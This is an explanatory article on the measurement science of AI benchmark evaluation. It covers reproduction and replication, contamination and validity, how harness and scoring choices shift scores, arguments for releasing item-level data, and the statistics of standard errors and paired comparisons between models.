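# Measurement science for AI evaluation: replication, meta-analysis and which benchmark results reflect real patterns

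## Benchmark scores and why they need checking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or office work done on a computer. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and customers, researchers and governments take the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Benchmarks have also influenced the field's development. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long slump in AI funding to poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987, and the deep-learning boom to a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012.

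Measurement science for AI evaluation studies how far benchmark scores deserve people's trust. It borrows from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with testing people, and from the methods that medicine and psychology use to check and combine their studies. It is needed because there are many AI evaluation results but comparatively little theory about how to produce or interpret them, as Truong and Koyejo (2026) observe in their textbook *AI Measurement Science*.

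### From one question to a published claim

Suppose a research group wants to know how well language models handle everyday arithmetic reasoning. The group copies 200 word problems from a website of school worksheets and names the set ShopMath. Each problem is called an item. One item reads, "Three pens cost $2. Mia buys twelve pens and pays with a $10 note. How much change does she get?"

To put this item to a model, the group needs a harness, the software that sends items to the model and scores what comes back. The harness wraps the problem in a prompt, and somebody has to decide whether the prompt asks for step-by-step working, whether the model may use a calculator, and how much text it may write before the harness cuts it off. These and similar decisions make up the setup, which covers everything in a test run apart from the model and the items. The setup can affect a model's score.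 BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, comes in one version where the model completes a piece of code and another where it follows a written instruction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that the same model gets different scores on the same tasks in the two versions.

Some parts of the setup are outside the tester's control. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that a model's answers vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words. One cause is that providers process many users' requests together in batches. Two providers may also serve nominally the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the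 model's internal numbers at lower precision. The guide also warns testers against adjusting the prompt until the score looks good and then reporting the score on the same items they used to adjust it.

When the model answers "Mia gets two dollars back," a scoring rule has to turn the sentence into a number. A rule that looks for the character "2" marks the answer wrong. A second language model acting as judge would probably mark it right, but the judge's own errors then enter the score, so the guide recommends checking a sample of its verdicts against human ones. The scoring rule can matter a great deal for longer tasks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, uses a coding benchmark (FrontierCode 2.0) that gives zero to any code change that fails a blocking check, however good the rest of it is. A rule that gave partial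 credit would score the same code differently.

If the model tries each item several times, the tester must also choose how to combine the attempts. Suppose it solves the pen problem once in four tries. The item contributes 0.25 if the tester takes the mean, 0 if the tester requires a majority of correct attempts, and 1 under pass@4, which counts an item as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. None of these rules is wrong, but they measure different things, such as how often the model solves the problem (the mean) or whether it can solve it at all (pass@4).

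Evaluators then average the scores over items, and often average again over benchmarks. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index combines nine benchmarks. Its 3,000 factual questions carry 15% of the total weight, while the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 carry 10%, so one terminal task counts for about as much as thirty factual questions. That may well be sensible, since the terminal tasks are far longer, but it is a judgement about what matters, and another firm could defend different weights.

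Public claims based on a benchmark average vary in how far they go beyond it. "Model A got 90% on ShopMath" describes results on 200 particular problems. "Model A would get about 90% on problems like these" is a broader claim. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and shows that they need different calculations. The uncertainty around generalized accuracy is wider because a different set of problems might have favoured a different model. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set while it remains unclear which would do better on similar problems. "Model A is good at arithmetic reasoning" is broader still, since it concerns an ability that should also show up in quite different kinds of problems.

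### The table under every score

Whatever the benchmark, a test run fills in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. For ShopMath it might begin like this, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | … | Average over 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 90% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 70% |
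| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 70% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 35% |

A response matrix is a table of benchmark results with one row for each model and one column for each item. If Y<sub>ij</sub> is the result of model *i* on item *j*, and there are *M* items, the usual score of model *i* is the average of its row, (Y<sub>i1</sub> + Y<sub>i2</sub> + … + Y<sub>iM</sub>) / *M*.

The averages in the last column omit much of the information in the table. Models B and C have the same average but disagree on four of the five items shown, so they may well have different strengths. Only B solved item 4, which even the top-scoring model got wrong. The item may be hard, or its answer key may be wrong. Readers with the table can investigate this, but they would have no reason to suspect a problem if they saw only the averages.

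Real tables are larger and messier. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a table of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and one of 134 rows by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software faults. Each row of the SWE-bench table is a model combined with a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it use tools and recover from errors, so a high score reflects both, and it takes further work to isolate the model's contribution. Tables can also have gaps. The one for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells are filled because older models were tested on an earlier, shorter list. A recent problem can look easier than it is because only newer models, which tend to be stronger, have attempted it.

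Most of these tables never become public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding item-level data (the record of how each model did on each item) after computing averages. The paper comes with a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, built to show that keeping the records is feasible.

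### A score that repeats perfectly and misleads

ShopMath's makers want to measure arithmetic reasoning. This is a *construct*, an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly and that a test is meant to measure through its items.

The group runs ShopMath ten times, and each time Model A gets 90% and Model B gets 70%. The scores have high *reliability*, meaning they change little when someone repeats the measurement. Another group then downloads the same 200 items and harness, copies the settings and gets the same two scores. This is a successful *reproduction*, a repeat of a study with the same items and procedure to check whether the results match. By now most people would feel fairly safe writing that A reasons better about arithmetic than B.

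A third group is less sure and writes 400 new problems of the same type. B gets 70% again, but A gets 61%. This is a *replication*, a test of a published finding with new data, and the finding does not replicate. B's steady score suggests that the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so A's lower score must have another cause. The worksheet site, including its answer pages, was in A's training data, and A had memorised many of the solutions. Researchers usually call the presence of test items in a model's training data *contamination*.

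The 90% was counted correctly, and anyone who runs ShopMath on Model A will get it again. The problem is the claim's *validity*, meaning how far the score supports what people conclude from it. The *Validity* chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work for people who design tests, states that validity always belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the test by itself. For example, the same 90% is poor evidence that Model A can reason about arithmetic but quite good evidence that it can recall answers from one website. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point with a hypothetical coding benchmark that passes every internal check while measuring memorised solutions. In both cases, more runs of the same items would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

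Two more groups each write their own set of 400 problems. Across the three studies, A's score minus B's is −9, −15 and +6 percentage points. A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of several studies of one question. In its simplest form, with studies of equal size, it takes their average, here −6 points, which favours B. But the three results differ by more than chance would plausibly explain with 400 problems each. Statisticians call such real variation between studies *heterogeneity*, and it is often more informative than the average. If the group that found +6 had only changed the names in the old worksheet problems and left the numbers alone, A's memorised answers would still have worked. The average would then be a poor summary, and the useful finding would be that A's lead depends on how closely the problems resemble the worksheets.

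Different sciences use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. The definitions above follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data and methods and "replicability" for separate studies that each gather their own data. Benchmarks don't quite fit these definitions, because the model generates new answers each time the same items are run. Even a faithful reproduction may therefore differ from the original score by a point or two.

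### Why more results do not settle the matter

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, contained more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 4, 2026. There are a few reasons to doubt that errors average out even at that scale.

The collection's 200,000 results cover less than 1% of the about 50 million possible pairings of those models and benchmarks. The results also come from different setups. For LLaMA 65B, an early open model, Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and the difference came from the harness. The average of the two, about 56, is not the model's score under either harness. A rival model that scored 55 would look weaker or stronger than LLaMA depending on which score was used.

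Benchmark results are also rarely replicated. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. A mistake in such a result can go unnoticed indefinitely because there is no other result to compare it with.

Language models and the benchmarks used to test them keep changing. A drug trial from twenty years ago tested the same drug that doctors prescribe today, but by the time anyone replicates a finding about a language model, its developer has usually released a successor. Benchmarks are replaced too. Artificial Analysis lists fourteen tests as "legacy", including MMLU-Pro and an earlier version of the Terminal-Bench test now in its index. A superseded model's score on an abandoned test is mostly of historical interest unless it reflects a pattern that also holds for later models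 and tests. The realistic aim of repeated testing is to establish such patterns.

### A working test of a real pattern

Philosophers call a regularity a "real pattern" if it is more than an accident of the data in which someone noticed it. For benchmark results, a workable definition is a regularity that recurs when people repeat the test, extends to new items, models or setups, and predicts results that were not used to find it.

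Researchers can check whether a result recurs by auditing published scores, rerunning the tests, and using error statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. A two-point lead that vanishes on the next run was probably due to chance. Model A's lead on ShopMath easily passes this check for recurrence.

To learn whether a regularity in benchmark scores extends beyond the original test, researchers alter the test items, replicate the finding with other models and prompts, and use meta-analysis to see how much the effect varies from study to study. Usually the regularity holds under some conditions but not others, and understanding it includes knowing those conditions. For example, it might hold for problems in English but not in Swahili, or only for small models.

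An analyst who searches thousands of models and benchmarks will find some striking correlations by chance, and a flexible enough statistical model will fit almost any table of past scores. The analyst should therefore hold some results back and test whether the pattern found in the rest predicts them. Statistical models that cover many benchmarks at once allow this kind of check. A more demanding check uses outcomes outside testing, such as whether programmers finish more work with models that have higher coding scores.

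A regularity can pass all three parts and still be mislabeled. For example, models that trained on the worksheet site do better on ShopMath than on fresh problems. This pattern would very likely recur, extend to other models with the same training data, and predict which new models will show a suspicious gap. It is real, but it reflects memorization rather than the reasoning that ShopMath was built to measure.

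## Auditing published scores and running the tests again

Anyone who wants to repeat a test first has to know how the original testers ran it. Published results seldom give enough detail.

### Missing settings

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results included the settings that a second tester would need. Their collection held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They sorted these into 50,461 records, each for one model, one benchmark and one metric (such as accuracy). For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that the model may write. For tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They counted a record as having a reproducibility gap if any required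 setting was missing.

By that rule, 96.5% of the records were missing at least one required item. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent record included its plan or limits. The requirements are modest. They leave out the random seed and the hardware, so a record could meet them all and the evaluation could still be impossible to repeat exactly.

Developers documented their tests less completely than outsiders did. The collection had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may exist elsewhere, because part of the collection was scraped from leaderboards and a developer may have put the temperature in a footnote of a PDF. That would make the records easier to complete, but for now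 a reader who wants to compare two scores has to search for the settings.

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether different reporters got the same score. They counted two scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale (five points on a scale from 0 to 100). They could check only the 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, and 7.2% of those diverged. But among 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) diverged.

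The 51.9% describes only the 181 groups, which are a tiny and non-random part of the collection, so it can't tell us what share of all benchmark scores would change if somebody else ran the test. The software that matched benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a hand-checked sample, so some of the disagreements may be between different tests. The five-point threshold also ignores chance, which can produce a gap of that size on a short benchmark. Still, large disagreements are common enough among the checkable scores that a score from a single source deserves some caution.

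### Borrowed scores

Unreported settings do the most harm when a table combines scores from different sources, as tables in reports on new models often do. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Only eight reran the comparison models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight included a third-party evaluation.

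Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 eligible ones, but the pool left out models whose documentation links to no paper, and these are probably the worst documented. Two language models coded each report separately, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that every quotation they relied on was in the report. No person has checked the coding yet. The two coders agreed well on these questions, so the counts may be off by a few reports, but it is unlikely that most developers rerun their rivals' models.

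Copying published scores is sometimes the only option, because a rival's model may be unavailable or too expensive to run. In *Rufus-Air*, a report on a model from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) copied scores carefully. They ran four models themselves, took the scores of six others from public sources, and listed the source of every number. They found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a score of 58.29 on the conversation benchmark Multi-challenge in a report from NVIDIA, but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The owner had changed the judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain the gap.

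Chang and colleagues also tested Tau2-Bench, where a second language model plays a customer who needs help, and found that changing this second model moved a score by up to 23.7 points. A table that reuses published Tau2-Bench scores could therefore rank the models in the wrong order even if every score is copied correctly.

### One model, two MMLU scores

The best-known disagreement of this kind dates from 2023 and concerns LLaMA 65B, which had published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The higher score matched the developers' paper. The lower one appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. In a forum thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user complained that the LLaMA developers had mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. Another user reproduced the paper's score with HELM, a harness from Stanford.

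Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The LLaMA developers had adapted the MMLU code written by the UC Berkeley team that created the benchmark, while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. A third program for running MMLU, HELM, was also in use.

All three programs gave the model the same multiple-choice questions, but they used different methods to determine which answer it had chosen. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word. The version of the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their wording. A model can rate C as the most probable letter but B as the more probable wording, perhaps because B is a more common phrase. If B or C is the correct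 answer, the model gets the question right under one program and wrong under the other.

A program can also let the model write freely and check which answer letter it gives. HELM used this approach by 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The team reran MMLU on the major models with the same five worked examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. It then published a comparison with the developers' own scores, along with every prompt and prediction, so readers could check any score they doubted.

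Batzner and colleagues attribute the 63.7 to HELM, while Analytics India Magazine attributes it to the Berkeley code. Both programs probably gave about the same result, since the forum user got the paper's score from HELM. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the choice of program changed the models' ranking. Falcon, a rival open model, fell below LLaMA when the researchers averaged the three scores.

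Batzner and colleagues found a similar trap in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). The formula is

perplexity = e<sup>*L*/*N*</sup>,

where *L* is the model's total prediction error on the text and *N* is the length of the text. One common script measures the length in tokens and another harness measures it in words. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by the first count and 8.79 by the second, with exactly the same predictions. Researchers use perplexity to check how much damage they do when they compress a model. If they measured the original in tokens and the compressed version in words, they would report damage that never happened.

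Changing an agent's scaffold (the program around the model) can even reverse the ranking of two models. Batzner and colleagues report results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computations in published research. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 42.2%. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

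### Checking a re-run item by item

It is often hard to tell why two averages differ. Batzner and colleagues had more evidence than averages because HELM publishes its results item by item. They reran three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks, which gave 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and compared each item's official score with its score in their own run.

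To check that both runs used the same items, they computed a hash of each item, a short code derived from its text. On Entity-Matching, where the model has to say whether two product listings describe the same product, both runs had 1,000 items with matching item numbers. But none of the hashes matched, a difference that the average scores alone would not have revealed. HELM draws the 1,000 items from a longer list with a fixed random seed, so that everyone should get the same ones. An update to pandas, a popular data-handling library, had changed the order of the list, so the same seed picked different items.

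On a set of logic puzzles called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia scored zero in the official run and slightly better in the new one. In the official run, Pythia began each answer with a line break. HELM treated this as the signal to stop and discarded the text after it, leaving the answers blank. Only the official answers began with a line break, possibly because the official run used a commercial hosting service and the new one used Hugging Face's software.

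WikiFact, a test of factual recall, deliberately uses a high temperature, so the answers vary from run to run. Here the two runs gave the same score about 92% of the time for all three models. That sounds reassuring, but it may mean very little. If a model has a chance *p* of getting an item right on any one run, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>,

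since either both succeed or both fail. For *p* = 0.04 this comes to 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. A model that got a different, random 4% of the items right each time would therefore agree with itself as often as these models did. (If some items are easier than others, agreement rises further.) Agreement between runs is weak evidence of consistency when the model fails almost everything.

Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether the model files, the numerical precision or the hosting software caused them. Conditions for a reproduction were nearly ideal, because the models were free to download, the recipes were public and the official results were available for every item. Even so, three of the 42 comparisons, all on Entity-Matching, were impossible.

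### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks under one harness

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited every step between the questions and the final score. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. Where they could, they kept the models' stored answers and changed only how the software scored them, so any difference in the scores came from the scoring method. To test earlier steps, such as the prompt, they had to generate new answers.

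They found 15 recurring kinds of failure, from wrong answer keys to inconsistent averaging. Some of the effects were enormous:

| Benchmark | Model | One method | Score | Another method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval | GPT-5.4 | Answer limited to 5 tokens | 0.3% | Answer limited to 16 tokens | 81.4% |
| CTI-Bench (root causes) | Gemma-4 | Ignore unreadable answers | 100.0% | Count them as wrong | 0.2% |
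| RedSage-Bench | Primus-Merged | Whole answer must match | 0.3% | Start of answer must match | 80.0% |
| RedSage-Bench | Gemma-4 | Read the written answer | 45.7% | Compare probabilities | 86.6% |
| RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | Read the written answer | 85.9% | Compare probabilities | 59.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the hosting service rejects any request for fewer than 16 tokens, so the harness was searching error messages for answers and occasionally found a matching letter. Gemma-4's perfect score came from only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. When Berriche and colleagues fixed the prompt and the extraction, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, which was not close to either figure in the table. The last two rows show the LLaMA problem recurring three years later. Gemma-4 beats Qwen3.6 if the tester compares probabilities but loses badly if the tester reads what the models write.

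These are extreme cases, and the typical effect was often much smaller. The choice of rule for extracting answers changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 points, and the choice between written answers and probabilities changed it by 2.8. On one vulnerability-scoring task, though, the treatment of unreadable answers had a median effect of 55.9 points. Smaller errors may also be more dangerous than absurd scores, because a score that is off by three points looks ordinary, while a leading model's score of 0.3% on a multiple-choice test will prompt somebody to check the log files.

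Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness that used the same procedure for all eight benchmarks, as far as the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They compared the old and new rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. The correlation was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the security questions from MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

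On MMLU-CS, all four models that specialize in cybersecurity fell three to seven places in the ranking. These drops are unlikely to be luck, even though MMLU-CS has only 100 questions. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

The new rankings are not necessarily right, because the common harness uses a language model to extract and judge answers, and Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that other choices would be defensible. But the audit shows that the original rankings depended heavily on details that most readers never see. The documentation was not enough to recover 44 of the 72 settings (nine for each benchmark). The exact figures apply only to cybersecurity, but token limits and answer extraction are part of nearly every benchmark, so similar faults probably exist elsewhere.

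### Joint tests by government institutes

In other sciences, laboratories check their methods by measuring the same sample separately and comparing the results. If each laboratory gets consistent results but the laboratories disagree, something in the procedure needs fixing. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a series of joint exercises by government institutes in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

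The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first joint testing exercise in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept to clarify how countries should test a model together. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise dealt with agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three network members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests.

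The main aim of these exercises was to improve methods. Their advantage over the published record is that the teams agree from the start to measure the same thing, so they can record every setting and trace a disagreement while the model is still available. They are less useful for checking the scores that companies advertise, because companies use their own setups and an institute would need the details to repeat the test.

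### What a re-run needs

A re-run also needs the same model, which is easy with open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy. But companies regularly withdraw older versions of models they host themselves, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Berriche and colleagues recommend that testers of such models at least publish the exact model name and the time of the run. A re-run can also require old software. Batzner and colleagues had to rebuild a HELM installation with the version of pandas from that period to recover the official Entity-Matching items.

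Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out agents, models that reason at length, repeated runs and human graders. Since nobody is going to rerun everything, it makes more sense to rerun the tests that important decisions depend on, and to save the models' answers every time so that others can later try a different scoring rule almost for free.

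Outsiders need a company's cooperation to audit its unreleased models and internal tests. By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. For re-runs, useful access would probably include the exact version of the model behind a published score, along with the company's prompts, harness and raw answers. Evaluators would also need permission to publish their score if it differed from the company's. They cannot check the company's numbers if they can only chat with the finished product.

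### Should item-level release be mandatory?

Item-level data would solve several of these problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should release it routinely. To make this easier, they built OpenEval, the archive of model responses mentioned earlier, which covered about 225,000 items from 64 datasets in April 2026. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a later paper from an overlapping group, goes further, arguing that release should be the default.

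Average scores cannot reveal faults in individual test items. Jiang and colleagues used the results of 66 models on 567 MMLU items to check whether the models that did well on the rest of the test also did well on each item. They did for most items, but on a few the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones, which suggests an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at 1,000 simple deduction puzzles. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. If the puzzles measured deduction, it should hardly matter which animal is the right answer. But when they grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, puzzles with the same answer largely ended up together. Some models apparently tended to name certain animals, such as the wolf, regardless of the puzzle.

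The main objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data. Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting benchmark data or keeping it behind closed interfaces. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy would widen the gap between the owners of the data and everyone else, and that open items and results help researchers detect contamination. Their reply is persuasive for benchmarks like MMLU, whose questions have been public for years, but much weaker for a new test with secret questions. Detecting contamination afterwards does not repair the test, so somebody has to write new questions.

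Evaluators can publish a good deal without revealing the questions. A table with the fingerprint of each item, each model's score on it and the settings of the run would have been enough to expose the Entity-Matching mix-up. Publishing the models' answers requires more care, since they often repeat the question. Berriche and colleagues export total scores and settings from their harness to the repository of Batzner and colleagues, but they withhold the content of individual questions on ethical grounds, which is understandable for a cybersecurity test. However, outsiders cannot find a wrong answer key if they cannot see the question. Evaluators could give trusted auditors the text under confidentiality and release it to everyone else once the benchmark is retired.

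A second objection, that release makes extra work for authors, is correct, but evaluators already produce these records when they run a test, and storing them takes few resources compared with running the models again. On balance, the case for requiring scores, fingerprints and settings looks strong. Whether to publish the questions as well should depend on whether they are already public.

### When two runs agree

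Few published benchmark scores have passed even the basic test of a second team rerunning the benchmark and getting the same score. A matching score is good evidence that the first team reported its result honestly and that the score does not depend on something peculiar to one computer or one day.

But two teams that use the same harness also share its faults. Anyone who ran GPT-5.4 on SecEval through the same hosting service with a limit of five tokens would have got a score near zero every time. A re-run also repeats errors in the answer key, marking the same correct answers wrong again. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among models to pick out suspicious questions and had an automated checker look up 998 of them. The checker confirmed an error in 238, though the rate across all questions, not just the suspicious ones, is surely lower. Re-running a test also fails to detect contamination,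 as in the ShopMath example.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the second team writes its own harness from the description of the test. Two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, so a matching score rules out many more explanations. If the scores differ, item-level records can show where. Sometimes one program is broken, as with the five-token limit. In other cases both work as intended but measure different things, as the Berkeley and EleutherAI programs did with LLaMA. The honest course then is to report both scores and say how each was obtained.

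## How much of a score difference is chance

Suppose one version of a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 items, and a newer version gets 83% with the same harness and settings. The newer version may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Two kinds of luck

Even when nothing in the setup changes, chance affects a score in two ways. *Item noise* comes from the choice of items. The benchmark's makers could have written a different 500 items of the same kind, and the new version would have scored lower on some of those sets. *Run noise* arises because a model can get the same item right on one try and wrong on the next.

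The usual measure of both is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far a score would typically land from its long-run average if somebody repeated the whole test with new items and new runs. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* unrelated items right, with one try at each, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the old version and 1.7 for the new one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the interval for the old version is about 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error under every published score.

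### Comparing two models on the same items

If the two versions had answered different items, the standard error of the difference would be

SE<sub>unpaired</sub> = √(SE<sub>old</sub>² + SE<sub>new</sub>²) = 2.5 points,

and the 95% interval for the 3-point lead would run from −1.8 to 7.8 points. But they answered the same items, and the item-level results contain more information:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
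|---|---|---|
| New version right | 375 | 40 |
| New version wrong | 25 | 60 |

The two versions did equally well on 435 items, so only the other 65 favour one over the other. A paired comparison gives each item +1 if only the new version got it right, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. These numbers average 0.03, which is the 3-point lead. Their variance is 65/500 − 0.03² = 0.129, so

SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(0.129 / 500) = 1.6 points.

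The interval is now about −0.1 to 6.1 points, a third narrower than the unpaired one, with no extra testing. Pairing narrows it because an item that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

The paired interval still barely includes zero. If the versions were equally good, each of the 65 items would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would happen about 8% of the time. The new version is probably better, but this test alone doesn't rule out that the two are equally good.

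Readers often see only the averages, so they can't do the paired calculation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a shortcut based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example, the paired error is 1.6 and the ordinary error is 1.8. By this rule, two models that score around 80% on 500 items need to differ by about 3.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

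### How many items would settle a 3-point gap

With the same proportions, about 550 items would push the lower end of the paired interval above zero. But a tester who planned for 550 would be disappointed half the time, because a true gap of 3 points comes out smaller than 3 in about half of all tests. Miller gives a formula that allows for this:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*².

Here *d* is the gap to detect and *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*. With *v* = 0.129 and *d* = 0.03, the test needs about 1,130 items. With 500 items, the chance of detecting a real 3-point gap is a little under half.

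Without pairing, the test would need about 2,630 items for each model. Detecting a 1-point gap would take nine times as many items as detecting a 3-point gap, or roughly 10,000 even with pairing, and few benchmarks are that large.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 items and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions make *v* equal to 1/12, not the 1/9 in the paper, so the answer should be about 730. The advice is still reasonable, since real benchmarks can easily have a larger *v*, as the one above does.

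### Separating run noise from item noise

Testers can reduce run noise without writing any new items by letting the model try each item several times and averaging the results. How much this helps depends on how much of the total noise comes from the runs. If each item is tried *K* times, the variance of the average score is

(item variance + run variance / *K*) / *n*.

Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Two tries per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds.

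Wang measured run noise and item noise on real benchmarks. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger, because items that are hard for one current model tend to be hard for others. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points to reach significance if the tester ignores pairing and runs each model once. Without adding problems, pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These findings come only from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang did not adjust for related items.

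Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run noise. Doing so can replace run noise with item noise, which averaging over repeated runs can't remove. In the example above, suppose that at temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer. An item with a 60% chance of success becomes a certain success, and one with a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. The run noise disappears, but the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, where run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

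### Agent tests with few, costly tasks

Agents work in many steps, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes one model's two attempts to fix the same software fault, both at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The attempt that continued with "Let me search" looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

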